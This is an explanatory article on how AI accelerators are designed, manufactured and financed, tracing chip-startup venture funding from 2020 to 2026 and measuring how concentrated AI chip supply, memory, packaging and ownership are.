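# AI chip startups and the concentration of AI compute supply

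## How AI chips are designed, made and paid for

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Building and running AI models both take a great deal of these chips' processing power, known as "compute". No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. One firm designs the chip, another manufactures it, others supply the memory that sits beside it, and others build the servers and data centre that house it. A chip startup usually does only the design and buys the rest from the same suppliers as its larger rivals.

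### Why neural networks run on special chips

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, often billions of them. To produce an output, the computer multiplies large tables of weights by the input and adds up the products, layer after layer. The sums within a layer don't depend on one another, so thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at once. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few complex cores that are good at long sequences of varied instructions, but most of that complexity goes unused in this work.

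Graphics also requires repeating the same calculation many times, once for each pixel on a screen. So the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell, already had many parallel cores when AI researchers needed them. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018), an early study of hardware as a tool of AI policy, describes this coincidence. AI's shift to GPUs is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, became the first entry in an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate below 25%.

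A GPU is a programmable, fairly general machine. A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), handles a narrower class of tasks, often for a single buyer. Hwang wrote in 2018 that specialised hardware is faster at its own job but has fewer other uses and is harder to change afterwards. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reaches much the same view of the current market, reporting that GPUs remain the default for training while custom chips do better on stable, high-volume work. Startups have difficulty relying on that stability because their engineers must settle a chip's design years before it earns much money, and AI researchers may have changed the models by then.

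### Training and inference

Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusting its weights to reduce errors. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A training run lasts weeks on thousands of linked chips, and nobody is waiting for any single step, so total throughput and how much data can pass between the chips matter most. During inference, a person or another program is waiting for the result, so delay matters a lot. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already used most AI compute.

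Language model inference has two phases that place different demands on the chip. First the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic and resembles training. Then it generates the answer one token (roughly, one word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't produce them in parallel, and it has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, identify this second phase as the one that GPUs and Google's accelerators handle inefficiently.

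The standard way to state the limit is a formula:

speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads. When I is low, adding arithmetic units does not make the chip faster.

Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the memory on an Nvidia Blackwell-generation accelerator delivers at most about 10,000 gigabytes a second. One pass through the weights therefore takes at least 14 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 70 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly offset this limit by answering many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation also has its own running record in memory, which the chip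 must reread for every token. For the same Llama model, Patel and Singh calculate that this record reaches 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been widening for a long time. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Fetching data from memory outside the chip also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put it at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for 64 bits, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, so the ratio matters more than the exact values.

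Designers have two main kinds of memory to work with. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips in a stack, up to 16 high, right beside the processor. On-chip memory (SRAM) is part of the processor itself. It is much faster, but takes up far more area for the same amount of data. The startup Cerebras took the second route to its extreme and made one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. According to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, this chip holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21 million gigabytes a second, some two thousand times the Blackwell figure above. The Llama model would still need four of them for its weights alone. Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM-only designs were plausible a decade ago and that language models then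 outgrew them, so that both Cerebras and Groq, another startup, had to add external memory later. (Both authors work at Google, which makes a competing chip, though the arithmetic bears them out on capacity.)

### From design software to the data centre

An accelerator begins at a fabless company, a firm that designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process from first plan to volume production into thirteen stages, most of which come before any silicon exists. Engineers decide what the chip is for and set targets for its speed, size and power use. They then describe its behaviour in a specialised programming language, using design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. Further software turns that description into a layout of logic gates and wires. Only about 20 to 30% of a typical complex chip is new work; the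 rest is ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, that the designer licenses from other firms.

Checking the design takes longer than any other step, up to 70% of the total effort on some projects, because errors are expensive to fix after tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory uses the layout to make a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, and one set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. An error found after tape-out can mean a new set and months of delay, and Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production anyway.

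The factory belongs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the most important foundry for AI. Its machines use light to print the masks' patterns on the wafer. For the finest patterns, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which requires equipment that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over three to four months in the factory. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the price of a leading-edge plant at tens of billions of dollars, not counting the know-how needed to produce a decent share of working chips. Nearly all accelerator designers therefore pay a foundry to make their chips.

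After the processor is made, advanced packaging joins it in one unit to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense, short wiring between them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the processor is manufactured about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before, by which time the designer must have the memory. A company with a working processor can't sell it without HBM and a place in the packaging queue, unless its design needs neither, which was part of the appeal of SRAM.

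High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has also become the largest component cost in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers four big American designers and finds that HBM's share of their spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The three HBM makers were effectively sold out.

From there the accelerator goes to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, and then into a data centre. Many buyers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data centre operators), such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out chips by the hour, and AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute that way.

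### Who pays

Estimates of what a new chip costs to design differ by a factor of ten or more. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts a leading-edge design at well over $400 million and 18 to 36 months. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates $725 million for a large chip on a 2-nanometre process (a recent generation of manufacturing), with software the biggest item at $314 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, that figure assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks such numbers are badly inflated, and reports that several startups it worked with got chips out on TSMC's older 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out.

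These figures cover different processes and different amounts of borrowed work, so they conflict less than they seem to. The low one is probably the better guide to what a thrifty startup spends on its first chip. It is little help in estimating the cost of staying in business, because the major vendors now release a new accelerator roughly every year, and a competitor has to pay for its next design before the last one has earned its money back.

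AI may lower the cost of chip design. Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor report that its AI agent turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor core in 12 hours. By their own comparison, the core performs about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011, so it is still far from an AI accelerator. Faster design also doesn't reduce the price of masks or the months a chip spends in the foundry.

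A startup therefore pays engineers for two or three years, then pays for masks and wafers, quite possibly twice, before customers have a chip to test. Customers will also want software that runs their existing models on the new chip. Cerebras started in 2016, recorded its first revenue in 2019 and had revenue of only $24.6 million in 2022. By the end of 2025, its annual revenue had reached $510 million and its accumulated losses were $905.3 million. Its founders attribute part of the wait for substantial revenue to selling their early systems before most companies wanted much AI compute.

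Early funding for a chip startup comes mostly from venture investors, who buy shares in private companies knowing that many such investments fail. Corporate investors often join them, and besides a return they may want early access to the technology or a stake in a possible rival. Cerebras raised $1 billion in February 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) lists AMD, which Cerebras names as a competitor, among the participants.

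Customers can also finance a startup through prepayments or loans, which give the startup cash without the sale of more shares and give the customer a claim on future supply. These deals also make the two companies more dependent on each other. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion as part of a supply agreement, and if that agreement ends for almost any reason other than a breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the balance immediately. Further up the supply chain, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines in them, according to Epoch AI.

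AI chip startups normally turn to the stock market last, once they have sales to show. In May 2026, Cerebras offered 30 million shares at an expected price of $150 to $160 each. The offering would raise at least $4.5 billion, several times as much as its last private round.

Government funding for chips goes mainly to factories. Sastry and colleagues put chip manufacturing subsidies at about $50 billion in each of the American and European CHIPS Acts, and some US plants have begun production with these subsidies. Governments are also chip customers because they fund computing centres for researchers.

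### Compute governance

Governments can also use their control over AI chips, or knowledge of them, to make and enforce rules on AI, which is called compute governance. Sastry and colleagues describe three uses: seeing who is developing advanced AI, influencing who gets the means to develop it, and enforcing limits on dangerous work. Export licensing is a common example. Under rules that the United States introduced in October 2022 and revised a year later, a company needs the government's permission to sell chips above a certain level of performance to buyers in China. Officials can count chips and stop shipments, but they can't control a public algorithm this way because anyone can copy it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls themselves provide no way to check where a chip ends up after the sale.

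Rules of this kind are easier to apply when they cover few companies, but investors and governments have been putting billions of dollars into creating more. A new designer adds a seller, but if it depends on the same foundry and memory makers as everyone else, the supply chain behind it may be as narrow as before. It is therefore unclear how funding new chip makers affects the concentration of supply or anyone's ability to govern AI through its hardware.

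## Chip companies in the AI investment of 2020

Venture investors put $52.1 billion into AI companies in 2020, according to PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment. AI chip companies received $3.4 billion of that, or about 6.5%. PitchBook's analyst Burke called the chip funding "muted" in *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*. It was only slightly more than the $2.9 billion of 2018, and the number of deals had fallen two years in a row. Healthcare, consumer products, business IT and autonomous vehicles each raised over $5 billion that year.

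The 6.5% measures how much investors were willing to risk on new chip suppliers, not hardware's share of all AI spending. It is based on startup funding, so it leaves out the chip development that Nvidia, Google and Amazon paid for out of their own revenue.

### Two counts of the same year

The other widely used count comes from the AI Index, an annual survey of AI based at Stanford University. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counts $42.2 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2020, about $10 billion less than PitchBook's total.

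Much of the gap probably comes from how each source defines an AI company. PitchBook sorts companies into segments by what they sell. The AI Index's data supplier, NetBase Quid, searched company descriptions for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It then dropped companies that had raised $400,000 or less over ten years, and kept the 7,000 most relevant of the roughly 7,500 that remained. A keyword search favours companies that advertise their use of AI. This one included an online education platform in China, whose funding helped make education the third-largest area of AI investment that year. It would have missed a chip designer that described its product only as a "parallel processor".

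The AI Index also grouped the companies by topic, and "Semiconductor, Chip, Data Centers, Processor" ranked ninth among the ten best-funded areas. Drug discovery came first with $13.8 billion, followed by autonomous vehicles with $4.5 billion and education with $4.1 billion. The text gives amounts only for these three. Assuming that no company counts toward two areas, that leaves $19.8 billion of the $42.2 billion total for all the others. The areas ranked fourth to eighth each raised at least as much as chips, so chips raised at most a sixth of the remainder, which is $3.3 billion or just under 8% of the total. The true figure could be much lower, but it can't be much higher than PitchBook's, even though this area also includes data centres.

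PitchBook has since revised its 2020 total. Hernandez (2025), in *Q4 2024 AI & ML VC Trends*, put it at $83.9 billion, 61% above the original figure. Databases like this one always grow a little as old deals come to light, but such deals are unlikely to account for most of the increase. PitchBook has probably widened its definition of an AI company, since the new count has 8,184 deals for 2020, about twice as many as Burke's edition had for any year. Dividing the old chip figure by the new total would give a share of 4%, but this would be unreliable because a wider definition may well have added chip companies too. The original 6.5% is more consistent because both of its figures come from the same list.

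### What counted as a chip company

In 2020 PitchBook's chip segment covered processors, software that shrinks AI models to fit on small devices, and "intelligent" sensors. Samsara, which sells cameras and tracking systems for truck fleets, had raised the most money in the segment, $930 million. Bitmain, in third place, makes machines for mining cryptocurrency, though it was also working on AI chips. Neither was a plausible new supplier of the processors that AI developers buy.

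Of these two, only Samsara affects the 2020 figure, since Bitmain raised its last big round in 2018. Samsara's latest round was $700 million, about three times the largest single round raised by any accelerator startup in 2020. If PitchBook counted all of it in 2020, removing it cuts chip investment by a fifth, to $2.7 billion, or 5.3% of the remaining AI total. The correction is fairly small as a share of all AI investment.

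Acquisitions make a bigger difference. The AI Index's broader total for 2020, $67.9 billion, adds acquisitions, stock market listings and minority stakes to private investment. It includes Nvidia's takeover of Mellanox, a maker of the networking equipment that links chips inside a data centre. Nvidia had agreed to pay $6.9 billion, twice as much as all the chip funding PitchBook counted and a tenth of that broader total.

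The Mellanox acquisition also accounts for much of the growth in AI investment in 2020. The AI Index reported that total investment rose by 40% and that acquisitions made up most of the total. However, its chart shows acquisitions at $18.9 billion, or 28% of the total, up from $8.5 billion in 2019. Mellanox would account for about two-thirds of that increase, and without it total investment would have grown by 25%.

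Even the broader total leaves out the largest chip deals of the year. AMD agreed in 2020 to buy Xilinx for $35 billion, and the AI Index's count can't include this deal because all the acquisitions in it add up to less than that. Xilinx was the leading maker of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Established companies were spending far more on buying one another than venture investors spent on new entrants. Hardware's share of "AI investment" in 2020 therefore depends more on whether such purchases count than on which database is used.

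### The main rounds

Five financing rounds from 2020 are fairly representative of what investors were buying. They total $946 million, or 28% of the year's chip funding.

SambaNova, a Californian company that builds complete AI systems around its own processor, raised $250 million in a round led by the asset manager BlackRock. Biren, a young GPU designer in Shanghai, raised $230 million in August in a round led by the investment firm Hillhouse. Investors valued Biren at 3.4 times its value after the previous round, by far the steepest rise among the chip rounds that Burke lists. Enflame, a Shanghai company that develops chips for data centres, raised $99 million in May at 1.8 times its earlier value.

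The other two rounds closed in the last ten days of December. Horizon Robotics of Beijing, which designs chips for driver assistance and self-driving cars, raised $150 million. It had a much clearer first customer than the others, because carmakers need a small, efficient processor in each vehicle and can't just install a data centre GPU. Graphcore of Britain, which later became well known for having large funding but few sales, raised $217 million from a group led by Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

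Burke noted that Graphcore now had $444 million in cash, enough to take a chip through tape-out on the most advanced manufacturing process. He put the cost of designing a chip on the 7-nanometre process, then near the leading edge, at $300 million. At that price, Graphcore could pay for one design and about half of the next, with nothing left for sales staff or to support itself while customers decided. The first design may cost much less, as SemiAnalysis found, but a startup also has to keep releasing new chips, and Burke called the resulting spending "astronomical".

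Without Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, the rounds total $796 million, only 1.5% of the year's AI venture funding. This count is incomplete because other accelerator startups also raised money, but clearly much less than the full $3.4 billion went to companies that could have competed with Nvidia's data centre chips.

Three of the five companies are Chinese. Burke thought Chinese startups had a funding advantage because they could raise money cheaply on their domestic stock market, while American and European ones were "struggling to achieve significant commercialization or exits". An exit is a sale or stock market listing that lets early investors cash out. The Chinese government also saw AI chips as a new field where China could compete from the start, after long importing its chips.

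### What investors expected

In 2020, investors in AI chip startups mostly hoped for an acquisition. Burke wrote that these startups had so far sold themselves to established companies before growing large, and that more acquisitions were likely. The model was Habana Labs, which Intel had bought for $2 billion in December 2019. Cambricon, a Chinese company, instead went public in July 2020, which gave its investors a way to cash out without a buyer. The listing valued it at $3.3 billion, or 59 times its annual revenue. That implies sales of only about $55 million, so it was not yet a large business.

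Burke believed that the leading makers of GPUs, CPUs and FPGAs were behind on an important problem, placing memory close to the arithmetic units, and would have to buy startups to catch up. Memory was the right concern, as Ma and Patterson's later work on inference shows. But a company can address a bottleneck without buying a startup, and Nvidia continued to sell GPUs with ever more high-bandwidth memory beside them.

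Burke also described the obstacles. AMD and Nvidia had the GPU market to themselves. AI developers had written their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and would have to redo some of that work to switch. Google and Amazon, which might have been a startup's best customers, had begun to design their own chips. Burke's conditions for a new design to sell included price, manufacturing process, ready-made tools for developers, and approval from the big cloud companies, which a startup could fail to get even if its chip met every technical condition.

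Several of his forecasts turned out badly:

- **The size of the market.** Burke expected sales of AI chips of all kinds to grow from $20.8 billion in 2021 to $33.7 billion in 2024, with more than half of the 2021 figure coming from chips in mobile phones. Nvidia's data centre business alone sold more than $100 billion in its financial year ending January 2025.
- **The decline of the GPU.** He thought that GPUs could lose market share to more efficient chips, many of them outside the data centre. GPUs remain the default for training, according to Patel and Singh's 2026 survey.
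- **The move to small devices.** He expected AI processing to shift towards phones, cars and sensors. PitchBook's own category for this, "edge AI", drew only about 5% of chip funding in the year to June 2025, by the figures of Zabelin (2025), in *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends*.
- **The sale of Cerebras.** Burke called a takeover on the scale of Habana the most likely outcome. Cerebras stayed independent and went to the stock market in 2026, seeking more than twice Habana's whole price from the share sale alone.

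The first two errors have a common cause. In 2020 the largest language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, and Burke saw it as a platform on which many companies would build products. But he didn't connect it to the chip forecast, in which growth would come from many small, varied uses that each suited a different chip. Instead, most of the growth came from one kind of program that ran in enormous data centres, which suited the company that already had the hardware, software and supply contracts.

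Burke was more accurate about takeovers in general. Graphcore eventually sold itself for less than its investors had put in. Horizon Robotics instead listed in Hong Kong in October 2024, at a valuation of $6.7 billion, according to Hernandez. So it's hard to call the 2020 investors wrong as a group. The best results went to investors who chose a company with a market of its own or who could wait six years.

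### Five times the money, but a similar share

By 2025 the sums were much larger. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest from the Japanese bank, cites PitchBook figures of $17 billion invested in AI chips that year, in 321 deals, out of $244 billion for AI as a whole. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI chips was $5 billion out of $255.5 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. All the amounts in the table are PitchBook's, as first published or soon after.

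| Period | AI chips | All AI venture funding | Chip share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.4 billion | $52.1 billion | 6.5% | Burke |
| 2024 | $8.8 billion | $141.1 billion | 6.3% | Hernandez |
| 2025 | $17 billion | $244 billion | 7.0% | MUFG |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | $255.5 billion | 2.0% | Crowdfund Insider |

Chip funding grew fivefold between 2020 and 2025, but its share of AI investment hardly changed because funding for nearly everything else in AI grew as much. The recent figures are provisional. The February 2026 edition of *AI VC Trends* (Zabelin, 2026) put chip funding for the last quarter of 2025 at $4.9 billion in 74 deals, and the May edition put it at $6 billion in 99 deals.

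More seriously, the chip segment no longer contains the same sort of company. By the end of 2024, PitchBook had added "GPU cloud" to the segment, a category for firms that buy GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, and rent them out. In 2025 the label changed to "chips", and the category included CoreWeave, the best known of these firms, which is a large buyer of AI chips but doesn't design any.

Zabelin's breakdown for the twelve months to June 2025 allows a rough estimate without these firms. The whole segment raised $11.7 billion, or 5.7% of AI venture funding. The category that includes CoreWeave raised $5.0 billion of that. Without this category, the segment's share falls to 3.3%, about half its 2020 level. "Processor design", where PitchBook puts companies such as Biren and Tenstorrent, raised $4.0 billion, only slightly more than the $3.4 billion of 2020, although the older figure also covers truck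 cameras and other sensors. On this evidence, funding for new chip designs grew much more slowly over those five years than funding for the whole segment.

The money has also gone to fewer companies. Over the same twelve months, the value of chip deals rose by 143% while their number fell by 27%. For example, Tenstorrent, which designs AI processors, raised $700 million in December 2024 from investors including several Samsung companies. That was a fifth of all chip funding that quarter. Its next large round, in October 2026, raised $1.5 billion, equal to 44% of all the AI chip investment PitchBook had counted in 2020. Cerebras raised about $1 billion in February 2026, also a fifth of that quarter's total.

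Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding Q1 2026* uses a broader count and gives a higher figure, with 80 chip companies raising $8.4 billion in the first quarter, 18 of them in rounds above $100 million. It covers the whole industry, including design software and the Japanese manufacturer Rapidus, which raised $1 billion. Most of the companies with the biggest rounds were working on inference chips or faster connections between chips. Investors had shifted from the many small markets Burke listed to the problems of running large models. Axelera AI, Etched, d-Matrix and MatX belong to this newer group of chip companies. Haranas (2026) lists all four, along with Tenstorrent, in *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*.

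Chip companies' share of AI venture funding fell to 2% in the first quarter of 2026, even though it was the second-best quarter for chip funding on record. The share fell because three developers of AI models, OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30.6 billion) and xAI ($20 billion), raised more than two-thirds of all AI venture funding that quarter. Without these three rounds, the chip share would have been 6%, close to its 2020 level. According to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together received 43% of all the money that startups in any industry raised in the first half of the year.

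Much of this money still reaches chip makers as revenue. Zabelin attributes the size of such rounds partly to the cost of training large models and building the infrastructure for them, and chips are a large part of both. A model developer that needs computing power this year has to buy or rent chips already in production, while a venture investment in a chip startup pays for a processor that may be ready in two or three years. In early 2026, investors were therefore giving far more to the customers of existing suppliers than to companies that hoped to compete with those suppliers.

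## How concentrated the supply of AI chips is

Competition authorities usually measure how few firms control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one firm's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Because the formula squares the shares, one very large firm raises the score much more than several medium-sized ones. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

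Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the index for most steps of AI production, mainly from market shares for 2025:

| Step | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
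| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has only three makers. If the largest has 57% of the market, a concentration index of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22% and 21%, since 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. A market with 2.4 firms of equal size would be just as concentrated.

At other steps, some suppliers are too small to be named in the data. Akimitsu squares only the named shares, which treats the rest of the market as if it were split among many tiny firms, so each index is a lower bound. This makes little difference when the leader is very large. TSMC's 90% share of packaging gives an index of 8,100, and a single rival with the other 10% would raise it only to 8,200.

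Uncertainty in the market shares is a bigger problem. Market research firms estimate the shares for memory, packaging and design software, and revise them from quarter to quarter. The cloud index uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. If TSMC's true share of packaging were 80%, the lower bound for packaging would drop to 6,400. Only the lithography figure is certain, because only ASML makes EUV machines. The ranking of the steps is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

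Akimitsu puts the share of the most advanced processors made in Taiwan as a whole at 92%, but doesn't give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of the world's capacity for processes of 5 nanometres and below, which would put the index at 7,225 or more.

### An index for accelerators

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators either, only an analyst estimate that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of them. That share implies an index of at least 7,396, because the index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares.

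Epoch AI's figures lead to a much lower result. By its estimates, Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) about 18%:

10,000 × (0.65² + 0.18²) = 4,549

The unnamed firms can't explain the gap between the two estimates, because the index would reach only 4,838 even if one company had the entire remaining 17%. One estimate is equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal firms and the other to a market of 1.4, so they must be measuring different things.

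Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. Analysts more often count revenue, which gives Nvidia a larger share because it charges far more for the same computing power. Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B300 chip is about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google pays Broadcom, which helps design its TPUs and has them made, only about $5,000 per H100-equivalent for the latest version in the data. At those prices, a company with 65% of the computing power would collect about 86% of the spending. The exact match with the revenue-based estimate is partly luck, because AMD's and Huawei's chips cost more than Google's, but the same sales can produce both a 65% share of computing power and an 86% share of revenue.

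Measured concentration also depends on whether the market includes chips that are rarely sold. Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design, either using them or renting them out. Excluding Google's chips raises Nvidia's share of computing power from 65% to 79%. Also excluding Amazon's chips, which are roughly 5% of the original total, raises Nvidia's share to 84%, for a concentration index of about 7,100.

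The higher index describes the market for a company that wants to own its accelerators. A developer that is willing to rent has more choice, so the lower index is a better measure of how concentrated the world's supply of AI computing power is, though it is still two and a half times the US threshold.

### Nvidia's share since 2022

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia had 100% of cumulative computing power until the autumn of 2022, 87% at the end of 2023 and 65% at the end of 2025. Much of this decline comes from gaps in the early data. The series covers Nvidia from the start of 2022, Google only from the last quarter of that year, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Nvidia's share fell by nine percentage points, to 78%, in the first quarter of 2024, but it would have fallen by less than two if those last three companies had not been added.

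New sales are a better guide than cumulative totals to what happened after early 2024. Nvidia sold about 61% of the new computing power in the first three quarters of 2024, when the data cover all five companies. To reach 65% of the cumulative total by the end of 2025, it must have sold about 64% of the computing power added after those three quarters. By the same arithmetic, Google's share of new computing power rose from 13% to about 20%, as it built more TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. So there is little sign that Nvidia lost share after early 2024, and Google seems to have gained share mainly from smaller designers.

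These numbers are rough, because most of the companies don't publish their chip sales. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue, divides it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price. This method gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million.

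Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a chip price based on manufacturing costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the total at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The accelerator index falls from about 4,700 at the low end of that range to about 4,330 at the high end, because a larger Google total also reduces Nvidia's share.

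The worst known error was for Amazon. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The difference is about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the roughly 20 million that all companies had sold by the end of 2025. An error of this size greatly changes the estimate of Amazon's share but doesn't change whether the market is concentrated.

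Epoch AI leaves out the chip designers it considers minor and thinks that together they account for less than 10% of the world's stock of AI computing power. This group includes the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, as well as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, so chip startups have added very little to the world's computing power despite a decade of venture funding. Measuring in H100-equivalents may slightly understate the startups' share because it ignores memory bandwidth, the main strength of Cerebras' and Groq's designs.

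### Who owns the chips

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, most of it in TPUs, while the other four relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

Ownership of AI compute is much less concentrated than supply as measured by the HHI, with five large buyers and one dominant seller. If Google has 25% and the other four share 46%, with none larger than Google, the HHI for ownership is between about 1,150 and 1,700, assuming the remaining owners are small.

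The ownership figures are less certain than the sales figures because Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown by customer. It has said, for example, that its top five cloud and hyperscale customers together accounted for slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI divides such totals using analysts' estimates, in which Microsoft is the largest buyer at about 21%, and checks the results against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly account for chips smuggled into China.

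Nvidia's more recent sales suggest that the hyperscalers' lead may have stopped growing. In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to customers it classes as hyperscale and $47.5 billion to all other customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the other customers had almost tripled in a year, which implies that their share of Nvidia's data centre sales rose from about 31% to 44%. But these figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the hyperscalers' share of all computing power may have risen or fallen.

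Owners also rent much of their capacity to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation).

### Why another designer adds little supply

Nearly every leading accelerator needs advanced processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and a place in a packaging line. The scarcest of the three limits how many accelerators the whole industry can make:

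accelerators ≤ min(W/w, M/m, P/p)

W, M and P are the supplies of wafers, memory and packaging available for AI, and w, m and p are the amounts that one accelerator uses. This formula does not include the number of designers. If packaging is the scarcest input, a new designer that gets a tenth of it leaves a tenth less for the others.

If the newcomer takes five percentage points of the accelerator market from Nvidia, the accelerator index falls substantially, from 4,549 to about 3,950. But the packaging index stays at 8,100, and the world has about as many accelerators as before.

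In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, according to Epoch AI. All other buyers, including every startup, shared the remaining HBM, worth about $3.5 billion. The four companies used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers, because phones and other products took most of those. A separate Epoch AI estimate, with slightly different timing assumptions, puts their share at over 90% for both packaging and memory and 12% for wafers. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and its share of CoWoS rose from 53% to 59%.

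The scarcest input has changed. In the winter of 2024–25, the four companies used 98 to 99% of all CoWoS capacity, but their share fell to about 85% after TSMC expanded quickly. Their share of the memory supply, which had been about two-thirds throughout 2024, rose because Nvidia's newer chips carry far more memory, up to 288 gigabytes compared with 80 on an H100.

The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and Chinese chip companies could then buy much less of it. The memory they couldn't get went largely to American designers. Epoch AI names the restrictions as one of two main reasons for the jump in Nvidia's share.

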